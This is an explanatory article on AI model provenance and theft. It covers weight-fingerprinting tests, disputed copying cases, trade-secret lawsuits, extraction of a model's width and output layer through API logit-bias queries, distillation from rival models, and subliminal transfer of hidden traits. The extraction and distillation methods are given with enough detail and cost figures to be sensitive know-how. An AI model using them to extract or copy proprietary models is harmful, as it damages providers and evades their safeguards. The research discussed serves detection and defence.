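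*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that starts with a pool of possible ancestors and measures how closely each one's outputs resemble the suspect model's. It then tests whether the closest candidate resembles the suspect more than chance would explain if all the candidates were equally similar to it. If so, the procedure adds that candidate to a list of likely ancestors, removes it from the pool and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when the closest remaining candidate fails the test.

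| Method | Models tested | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TokenPrint | 32 | Gave a higher score to a pair from the same group than to a pair from different groups 86% of the time |
| Stemma | 56, in 770 pairs | Found 87.8% of related pairs with a 1% false positive rate |
| LLMPrint | 5 base models and 693 variants | High detection rate, with false positives near zero |
| Model Provenance Set | 455, of up to 3 billion weights | With two ancestors among 50 candidates, found both in 96% of cases and listed 2.1 models on average |

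These figures are not directly comparable because the researchers chose different models and measured different things. In large-scale screening, even a 1% false positive rate could produce more false matches than true ones. If ten of 1,000 models derive from the original, a test with Stemma's accuracy would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about ten others, so an accuser would need further evidence before naming anyone.

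A similarity score based on models' answers can suggest where to look for a parent, but it cannot distinguish inherited weights from similar training data. In TokenPrint's results, three pairs of Pythia models that learned from identical data but shared no weights had an average score of 0.48, higher than the 0.39 for three fine-tuned models and their parents. Correcting for shared vocabulary narrowed the difference to 0.35 against 0.33. Wu and colleagues also looked for the parents of five models that DeepSeek had made by training other companies' base models on answers from its R1 model. The true parent was among the two closest candidates in all five cases but ranked first in only one.

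Qiu and colleagues criticise earlier methods for using similarity thresholds with no proven error rate. They guarantee that, given enough prompts, their own procedure's list should contain all of the true ancestors at least 95% of the time. This guarantee offers less protection to an innocent developer, because a model trained on much the same data as the suspect could stand out from the pool, and the procedure might then list it as an ancestor.

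Stemma's error rates also apply only if the suspect's provider does not try to evade the test. A provider that recognised the questions could answer them differently or refuse. Hu and colleagues found that the variants LLMPrint missed had usually lost a good deal of general ability, which suggests that evading detection through ordinary retraining tends to make a model less capable.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5

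In late May 2024, a small team that included two Stanford undergraduates released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images as well as text. Other developers soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest.

Llama3-V and MiniCPM had the same structure and configuration file, according to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code*. This pointed to copied code but did not show that the Stanford team had copied the weights. The website BestHub described experiments on the weights themselves. MiniCPM's weight file ran under Llama3-V's code after the variables in the file were renamed. Adding a small amount of random noise to MiniCPM's weights produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V.

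The most telling evidence concerned the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, ancient Chinese texts written on strips of bamboo. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor and ModelBest's chief scientist, said his team had scanned and labelled the slips itself and never published the data, according to Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*. Yet Llama3-V could read the slips, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. Another team could have developed a similar architecture independently, but it is hard to see how it could have acquired this skill and these errors without MiniCPM's weights or outputs.

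The two students apologised on 3 June and admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into 'propaganda'* (2024). They said a third team member had written the code. SCMP's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* quotes them as saying "our architecture is very similar", which does not mention the weights. The case for copied weights therefore rests mainly on the technical evidence, which the apology made more credible.

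As their names indicate, both models were presented as extensions of Meta's Llama 3, so their language components would probably have matched even if the students had never used MiniCPM. An investigator would therefore have had to compare the weights of the parts that ModelBest had added or changed.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. The model divides its feed-forward networks into "experts", a design called mixture-of-experts. Within days, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of making the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling". Upcycling means copying an ordinary model's feed-forward networks to create the experts, then training the result further.

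Yoon, Chun and colleagues based the accusation in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) on the four weight matrices that each layer uses to relate tokens to each other, known as Q, K, V and O. For each matrix, they calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights are spread around their average. This gave each model four curves showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. They rescaled each curve to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then calculated the correlation between different models' corresponding curves.

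For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. Among twelve models, most correlations between different models were between 0.3 and 0.7. The paper also showed that models known to be derived from others had almost the same curves as their parents. One of these was an earlier Qwen model that Alibaba had made by upcycling, which is the closest precedent for the paper's allegation about Pangu.

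Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reported that the company acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences. The original GitHub page disappeared, but archived copies remained.

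The main weakness of the accusation is that the statistic captures little information about the model. The method reduces billions of weights in Qwen2.5-14B to 192 numbers, four for each of its 48 layers. Shuffling all the weights within each matrix would destroy the model but leave these numbers unchanged, so a high correlation cannot show that individual weights correspond. Two developers that used similar designs and training settings might also get similar curves from separate training runs.

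The curves also contain less information than 48 independent points would. When comparing models of different depths, Yoon and colleagues filled in missing points by assuming that the spread changes smoothly from layer to layer. Smooth curves often correlate strongly by chance, just as any two quantities that rise over time do.

HonestAGI also did not establish how often unrelated models would exceed a given score. Its sample of twelve models was small, and correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, not far below Pangu's 0.927. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), a later comparison of several methods, reports that a score it abbreviates as PDF was high even for models of independent origin, while the scores from two methods that compare the weights more directly stayed near zero. PDF is apparently the "parameter distribution fingerprint" of Yoon and colleagues. If so, correlations as high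 as the one HonestAGI found extraordinary may be common among unrelated models.

HonestAGI later added comparisons of other components, including small constants called biases, which earlier Qwen models use and most other open models do not. *LLM-Fingerprint*, a re-upload of the group's project page, concedes that one or two kinds of overlap could be coincidence but argues that Pangu has too many. These comparisons use the same statistic, so they share its weaknesses. Anyone could also copy the use of biases from Qwen's published architecture. The page also mentions messages from people who claimed to work on Pangu, but the group could not confirm their identities.

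The evidence justified a closer look at Pangu but did not establish that Huawei had copied Qwen. The denial does not settle the matter either, because it comes from an interested party. Both companies have published their weights, so anyone can apply a test that matches individual units between the two models. A strong match would be hard to explain without inheritance. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence against copying, because Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, about 17 times as much as Llemma's further training, and that much training could erase a match. Yoon and colleagues cited this figure as proof that their fingerprint survives very long retraining, but that assumes the disputed claim that Pangu began as Qwen.

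### From shared ancestry to copying

Even an overwhelming match between two sets of weights does not show which model, if either, was derived from the other. If Birch's model matches Alder's, Birch may have started from Alder's, Alder may have started from Birch's, or both may have started from a third model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not distinguish these cases. Release dates can help, but a company may have had a model for months before releasing it. A series of copies saved during training would be better evidence, because an honest developer could use them to show how its weights developed from random numbers.

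A match also doesn't show whether a model was used or released with permission. Miqu would match Llama 2 just as closely if nobody had leaked it. When the parent is an open-weight model, disputes are usually about whether the developer followed the licence, for instance by giving credit.

Getting the weights is often harder than running the test, since a competitor that runs a copied model privately has little reason to hand them over. If the original model is closed, outsiders cannot check the owner's findings even when the suspected copy's weights are public. An auditor or court-appointed expert could receive both sets of weights in confidence and publish only the result. The calculation might take less than a minute, but both companies would have to agree to it or a court would have to order it.

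## How designs and training methods reach competitors

A company that wants to match a rival's model without its weights needs to know how the rival designed and trained it. Developers publish much of this information. Engineers take some of it with them when they change jobs, and customers have sometimes calculated part of a hidden design from API responses.

A model's design includes the number of layers, the width of the network (how many numbers represent each token), the arrangement of experts and the method of attention. Training know-how includes the data mixture, the schedule for reducing the size of weight adjustments during training and the lessons of failed experiments.

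### Designs that developers publish

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router chooses a few experts in each layer for every token. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains two changes that DeepSeek made to this design. DeepSeek split each expert into several smaller ones and had the router choose proportionally more of them. This keeps the amount of calculation the same but gives the router far more possible combinations. For example, splitting each of 16 experts into four raises the number of combinations from 120 (choosing 2 of 16) to about 4.4 billion (choosing 8 of 64). DeepSeek also added shared experts, which process every token and learn patterns common to all text.

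DeepSeek changed the attention mechanism too. A model that is writing a long answer stores "keys" and "values" for every earlier token, and these can fill a chip's memory. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast language models can generate text, describes DeepSeek's solution, called multi-head latent attention. The model compresses the keys and values into one short list of numbers, stores only that list, and expands it when needed. For each token, a layer of DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers, where a conventional design with the same number of attention heads would store about 33,000. (Each head relates the tokens to each other in its own way.)

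DeepSeek published these designs, and other developers adopted them. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with Kimi K2, from Moonshot, and A.X K2, from the South Korean company SK Telecom. The figures come from *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and the developers' descriptions of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

| | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Kimi K2 (2025) | A.X K2 (2026) |
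|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 688 billion |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | 33 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Width | 7,168 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Experts to choose from | 256 | 384 | 256 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 | 64 |

In its technical report, Moonshot acknowledges that Kimi K2's architecture is similar to DeepSeek-V3's and explains the changes. Moonshot's experiments had shown that adding experts improved the model even if the number used per token stayed the same. Doubling the attention heads from 64 to 128 reduced prediction error by only about 1%, while adding 83% to the computation needed for very long texts.

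SK Telecom then used Moonshot's findings, which it credits in its report for the choice of 64 heads. It credits other researchers for latent attention and for a "gate" that adjusts each head's output. The company's previous model, A.X K1, used a scheme to keep training stable, inspired by Google's Gemma and an early GLM-4 model from Z.ai. SK Telecom dropped it from A.X K2 as redundant. Each company had permission to learn from the experiments that others had paid for.

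Separately trained models end up with different weights even if their designs match, so these similarities do not mean that the models share weights. Moonshot reports that it pretrained Kimi K2 itself, on 15.5 trillion tokens.

According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), DeepSeek had released six models with the DeepSeek-V3 architecture by mid-2025. DeepSeek made one of them, R1, by training V3's base model further, so R1, unlike Kimi K2, inherited that model's weights. A list of layer sizes would not reveal this difference.

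A matching design isn't evidence of wrongdoing. A published design is no longer a trade secret, and others may use it unless a patent covers it. Developers can also arrive at some of the same numbers independently. Engineers often choose multiples of 1,024 because they suit the chips, and 7,168 is seven times 1,024. Three companies are less likely to have chosen 61 layers independently, but Moonshot had already said where its design came from.

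Publication can pass on training methods as well. In January 2025, DeepSeek's report on R1 described how the company had used reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason. It also described two approaches that had not worked well: scoring each step of a solution separately, and searching through possible solutions in the way that some game-playing programs do. Competitors could use this to decide whether to spend computing power on the same ideas. But DeepSeek and Moonshot did not release their training data. A technical report also usually covers only a small part of the experiments behind a model, so people who worked on the model know much more than the report's readers.

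### Engineers who change employers

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and a later indictment raised the number to over 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Another company could use this information about training infrastructure only if it had suitable chips or could get them made.

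While Ding worked at Google, a Chinese technology company called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors said Zhisuan's documents described plans to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but he left the theft convictions in place. Chhabria wrote that the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former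 Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, though Business Today reports the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

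The trial established that Ding had taken the documents, but not that any competitor had used them. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Prosecutors did not need to prove that he had, because copying a trade secret with the intent to benefit someone other than its owner can be theft. In June, Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported. No evidence has emerged that Zhisuan built a system from the files.

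Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued OpenAI over trade secrets that departing staff had allegedly taken. According to the complaint, eight xAI engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. It alleged that one engineer, Xuechen Li, had uploaded Grok's entire source code to personal cloud accounts, and that another had copied source code to a personal device before joining OpenAI. The law firm Beck Reed Riden covered the litigation in posts on its website, including *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*.

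xAI sued Li in August 2025. On 2 September it obtained a temporary order that kept him from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its confidential material. The court considered xAI likely to win against Li, but this was a preliminary finding and not a verdict. The FBI had searched Li's home and seized his devices, and prosecutors told him that he was the subject of a criminal investigation. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

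xAI sued OpenAI later that September and had to connect the company to the alleged theft. OpenAI replied that Li had never worked there and that the other engineer had deleted his files before he started. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case but allowed xAI to revise its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". The order against Li had also made it harder for xAI to argue that OpenAI had used his files, because the order stopped him from bringing them to work.

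xAI's revised complaint focused on know-how. According to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, xAI alleged that OpenAI knew it was behind in reinforcement learning and other post-training techniques that Li understood, and wanted to learn about them before Grok 4 came out. Lin ruled that discussing a candidate's past work in an interview was routine and did not by itself suggest a request for secrets.

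On 15 June 2026 the judge dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the same claims again, though it could appeal. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

No court has decided whether OpenAI received or used xAI's secrets. At the stage when Lin ruled, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim. The case ended before trial.

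### Calculating a model's width through its API

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture and size from its technical report, citing competition and safety. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers could calculate one part of a model's design, its width, from what some APIs returned.

Their method uses the last step in a language model's calculation. After processing a prompt p, the network has a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector g(p), where h is the width. It multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

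z = W g(p)

The result z contains a score for every possible next token, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. A vocabulary often has around 100,000 tokens, while the width is usually a few thousand, so only h numbers determine a much longer list of scores.

Suppose a tiny model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four words, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). A customer who cannot see W or the hidden vectors sees these scores:

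| Next word | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| blue | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| green | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| grey | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The third column is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would also give a column that the customer could make by combining the first two. The rank of a table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none can be made by combining the others. Here it is 2, the same as the width. If the width had been 3, a third prompt would normally have given a column that could not be made from the first two.

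In general, the customer puts the scores from n prompts side by side in a table Q. Because Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors, the rank of Q is at most h. Once n exceeds h, the rank almost always equals h.

Computers round numbers, so real columns never fit each other perfectly. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated the table's singular values, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction. These values drop sharply once the genuine directions run out and only rounding errors remain. The position of the drop was within one of the true width for five of the six open models they tested, including Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048. For the smallest version of GPT-2, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively used only 757 of its dimensions.

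Commercial APIs did not return all the scores. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a "bias" to the scores of up to 300 tokens, to make the model use those words more or less often. A customer could add a large bias B to four unlikely tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was originally the most likely. If y is the logarithm that the API returns for each token, the original difference in score between the top token R and a promoted token i is

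z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

For instance, with a bias of 20, the API might return −3 for the top token and −1 for a promoted one, so the promoted token's original score would be 18 below the top token's. Each query revealed four scores this way. The customer needed scores for only somewhat more tokens than the model's width, not for the whole vocabulary.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models. OpenAI confirmed that every width they calculated was exactly right, but asked them not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models.

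| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers could also recover the matrix W itself, apart from an unknown transformation that mixes its columns. They did this for ada and babbage and then deleted the data. W is only the last layer, and they saw no obvious way to extend the method to the layers before it.

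A competitor would have gained little from knowing a model's width. Wider models tend to have more weights, but DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 have the same width even though Kimi K2 has about 370 billion more weights. Width also does not reveal the number of layers, the arrangement of experts or anything about the training data. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. Their result mattered because nobody had previously extracted exact information of this kind from a commercial language model.

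After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers suggested was to stop customers from using biases and seeing probabilities in the same query. This makes the method more expensive but does not fully prevent it, because a customer who can set biases but sees only the chosen token can adjust the biases until a different token appears, and work out the scores from that. The best version of this approach needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when the API also returned probabilities. A provider could instead add noise to the scores, or add false dimensions that make the model look wider than it is.

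The algebra still applies to any service that returns detailed enough scores, but it does not work where an API returns only text and offers no control over the scores. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the scores just enough to hide the rank without making the model less useful.

Outsiders can still make rough guesses about how many weights a model uses per token from its speed, because a chip normally has to read all those weights from its memory each time it produces a token. Suppose a model runs on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which together can read about 27 terabytes a second, and produces 100 tokens a second for one customer. It can read at most 270 gigabytes per token, so it uses at most 270 billion weights per token if each takes up one byte. But the customer usually doesn't know which chips the provider uses, how many it uses or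 how precisely it stores the weights. Some providers also use techniques that produce several tokens for each reading of the weights, which makes the calculation unreliable.

### Independent discovery

A competitor that learns a training method can apply it with its own data, code and starting weights, so comparing its model's weights with those of the original developer's model will not reveal the transfer. Beck Reed Riden argues that even if investigators found some of xAI's code on OpenAI's computers, they would need extensive access to OpenAI's internal systems to trace the code's effect on a finished model.

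The competitor may also have discovered the method independently. For example, Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness in commercial APIs as Carlini and colleagues at about the same time. Researchers at different companies read the same papers, use similar chips and face similar problems, so they often try the same ideas.

A competitor's use of the same method is stronger evidence of a leak when the competitor was unlikely to discover the method on its own. Suppose an investigator initially puts the chance that a newly hired engineer passed on a secret method at 20%, and assumes the new employer would certainly use the method if it learned it this way. The employer then starts using the method. If 60% of similar companies would have discovered it on their own by then, the probability that the engineer passed it on rises only to 29%. If just 5% would have, it rises to 83%. These discovery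 rates are hard to estimate, particularly for methods that companies keep secret.

Courts have sometimes inferred copying from the speed of a competitor's progress. In 2019, the self-driving car company WeRide won a preliminary order from a US court against AllRide, a company founded by WeRide's former chief executive. AllRide had demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after an employee's last day at WeRide, and WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide, the position WeRide's code required.

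This argument is harder to make about language models because many companies release improved models every few months. A sudden improvement may come from a stolen method, more computing power, better data or a newly published paper, and the accused company does not necessarily have to show which. In July 2026, a US appeals court overturned a $40 million verdict in a non-AI case because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the defendant had to prove the claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*.

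Shared accidental details are better evidence of copying than shared good ideas, because two teams are unlikely to make the same arbitrary mistakes independently. In a 2015 case between the software companies Autodesk and ZWCAD, a court let the claims proceed after Autodesk alleged that ZWCAD's products had the same bugs as its own. An engineer who copies source code may copy its bugs too, but one who remembers only how a method works will write new code with different bugs.

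A company accused of taking a method can defend itself with dated records of the experiments that led to it. But such records help little when the secret is that something does not work. If a new employee warns colleagues that an approach failed at a previous employer, the colleagues may save months of computing time by never trying it, leaving no experiment for an investigator to find.

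## How a model learns from a competitor's outputs

A company that has neither a rival's weights nor its training methods can still buy answers from the rival's model and train its own model on them. This is called distillation, with the rival's model as the teacher and the company's own model as the student.

### From prompts to a trained student

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the output of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and documented each step in *s1*. They first chose 59,029 questions from 16 sources as prompts. About half were maths problems from websites, and others came from science olympiads, law school admission tests and a Stanford doctoral exam.

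A developer that runs short of questions can have a model write more. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues started with ten trivia questions and their answers. They showed ChatGPT five pairs at a time and asked for similar ones until they had another 6,000.

The s1 team sent every question to Gemini through its API and saved both the reasoning trace and the final answer. It dropped failed queries and badly formatted examples, which left 51,581 examples. It then removed every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. From these it picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. The team also removed questions that overlapped with the tests it planned to use. It did not remove wrong answers, and an automated grader judged only 53.6% of the final 1,000 to be correct.

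Selection mattered more than quantity. Training on 1,000 random examples gave much worse results than training on the chosen 1,000, and training on all 59,000 was not substantially better.

The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about seven chip-hours, or $14 at $2 per chip-hour. The $14 excludes the cost of the queries, the experiments that led to the final selection, and Alibaba's pretraining of Qwen, which cost far more.

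### Matching probabilities and imitating text

If the student's developer can see the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token, it can train the student to match all these probabilities at each position in a text. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is then

L = Σₙ Σᵥ p_T(v) log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

Here n indexes the positions in the text and v indexes the tokens in the vocabulary. At position n, the teacher gives token v the probability p_T(v) and the student gives it p_S(v). The loss is zero if the two models give identical probabilities.

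A developer that has only the teacher's text uses a simpler loss:

L = −Σₙ log p_S(yₙ)

where yₙ is the token that the teacher actually wrote at position n.

Suppose at one position the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, "wolf" 0.3 and "fox" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The first loss is about 0.12, and reducing it makes the student raise "dog" and "wolf" and lower "fox". If the teacher writes "dog", the second loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Reducing it makes the student raise "dog", but the student doesn't learn that the teacher gave "wolf" a higher probability than "fox".

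With enough samples, the teacher would write "wolf" three times as often as "fox", and the student would learn that ratio too. On average, the losses for training on samples and on full probabilities differ only by an amount that does not depend on the student, so they have the same ideal solution. But full probabilities give the student much more information at each position than samples do.

Outsiders usually have to use the second loss because commercial APIs return text and at most a few probabilities. For this reason, Zhang, Liu and colleagues could not match the probabilities of OpenAI's o1-mini (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, 2026). Different companies' models also tend to divide text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher can get its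 full probabilities.

A model can learn from another model's outputs even when it sees only a short list of probabilities. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) passed a preference for bears from one small model to another using only the probabilities of the teacher's most likely tokens at each position. Lists of 5 to 30 tokens worked better than the whole vocabulary of about 50,000.

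### Reasoning, grades, tasks and tool use

A competitor can use a teacher model for more than finished answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes queries for reasoning traces, grades, training tasks and demonstrations of tool use. The company attributed these queries to competitors.

Reasoning traces show the student how to reach an answer. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, which reveals little about the method. A trace includes the choice of approach, the intermediate results and the checks, and the student trains on all of it. In one set of experiments, traces from DeepSeek's R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens.

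When the teacher acts as a grader, the student writes answers, the teacher scores each one against a list of criteria, and the scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. A score contains much less information than a long answer, but because it rates the student's own attempt, it can correct mistakes that the teacher would never make. Grading also works for tasks that no program can check, such as explaining something clearly. Because judging an answer is often easier than writing one, a student might surpass its grader at some tasks.

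A model's grades can also help developers select training data. The s1 team used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge which questions the Qwen models had solved and to sort questions by subject. The finished s1 model therefore depended on models from three companies, although it imitated the text of only one.

Reinforcement learning needs many problems whose answers a program can check. A teacher model can write the problems, and perhaps the checking programs too. The student model then improves by trial and error, and may never train on an answer the teacher wrote.

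A model that uses tools can search the web, edit files and run commands. A trajectory is the record of a teacher model's work on a whole task. It shows which tool the teacher used at each step, what the tool returned and how the teacher recovered from errors. Web pages seldom record work in this form. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes training on trajectories as a common way to make smaller, cheaper agents.

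### What students gain

In 2023, several groups reported that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers performed nearly as well as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues tested this claim by training models of up to 13 billion weights on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

On tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, however, the students did no better than before the training, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-weight Llama's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The students had learned ChatGPT's style, and the crowd workers had mistaken their confident, tidy answers for correct ones. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student trained on 150 million tokens did too in 81% of cases, up from 13%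 before training.

The same Llama did much better when Gudibande and colleagues trained it only on trivia questions like those in the test. Its score rose from 20 to 27. They concluded that copying a narrow skill was feasible, but that copying ChatGPT as a whole would take an enormous dataset or a better base model.

Base models have since become much better, and the s1 results show how far a small amount of well-chosen data can improve one. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-32B solved 8 before training and 15 after it. Gemini solved 18. Muennighoff and colleagues then raised their model's score to 17 by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop reasoning, a technique that did not rely on Gemini. DeepSeek trained a model of the same size on 800,000 examples, and it scored 72.6%, or about 22 problems.

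A thousand examples, nearly half of them wrong, could hardly have taught Qwen much new mathematics. It probably learned to work at greater length and check its results, using knowledge it already had. This fits the 2023 conclusion that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, although a 2025 base model had learned much more.

Many commercial providers now hide their models' reasoning. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) compared how much a student model gained from training on a teacher's answers alone and on those answers plus approximations of the hidden reasoning. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and one student was Qwen2.5-7B. The scores are percentages on MATH500 (competition problems) and JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics).

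| Training data for Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers with approximate reasoning | 76.0 | 43.7 |
| Reasoning traces and answers from DeepSeek's R1 | 72.2 | 43.7 |

The student remained far behind GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 91.4 and 85.1. Collecting 10,000 answers cost $173. The student's MATH500 score rose from 67.0% with 5,000 queries to 80.8% with 15,000. Its coding score with approximate reasoning was 28.9%, the same as before any training.

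On MATH500, training on approximate reasoning raised the student's score by 7.6 points compared with training on answers alone, but by 4.8 points compared with the original student, because training on answers alone had lowered its score. Compared with training on traces from R1, an open-weight model that shows its reasoning, the gain was 3.8 points on MATH500 and zero on JEEBench. A second student, Llama-3.1-8B, did better with R1's traces, scoring 59.6% compared with 52.4% for approximate reasoning. A competitor accused of copying a closed model could argue that training on an open one would have helped nearly as much. That argument fails when the closed model is much stronger than any open alternative, which is also when a competitor has most to gain from copying it.

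A student model can get worse at a subject that its training data rarely covers. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on GPT-5-Chat's answers to general conversation, only 3.4% of which concerned mathematics. With an existing method, the student's MATH500 score fell to 44.0%. A newer method that made better use of the few maths examples raised the score above its starting level, to 49.6%.

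### Subliminal learning

Students can also pick up traits that no reader would find in the training text. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a teacher model to love owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more often, although it had never seen the instruction or any text about owls.

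How strongly the trait passes depends on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats. A student that could adjust all its weights named the cat only 3% of the time. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less computation because it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, the figure rose as high as 87%, and the effect was strongest with the smallest matrices.

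*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributed subliminal learning entirely to LoRA. That conclusion now looks too strong, because Feng and colleagues found that larger datasets and penalties on large weight changes also strengthened the transfer, and Tang and colleagues observed it in a small model without LoRA.

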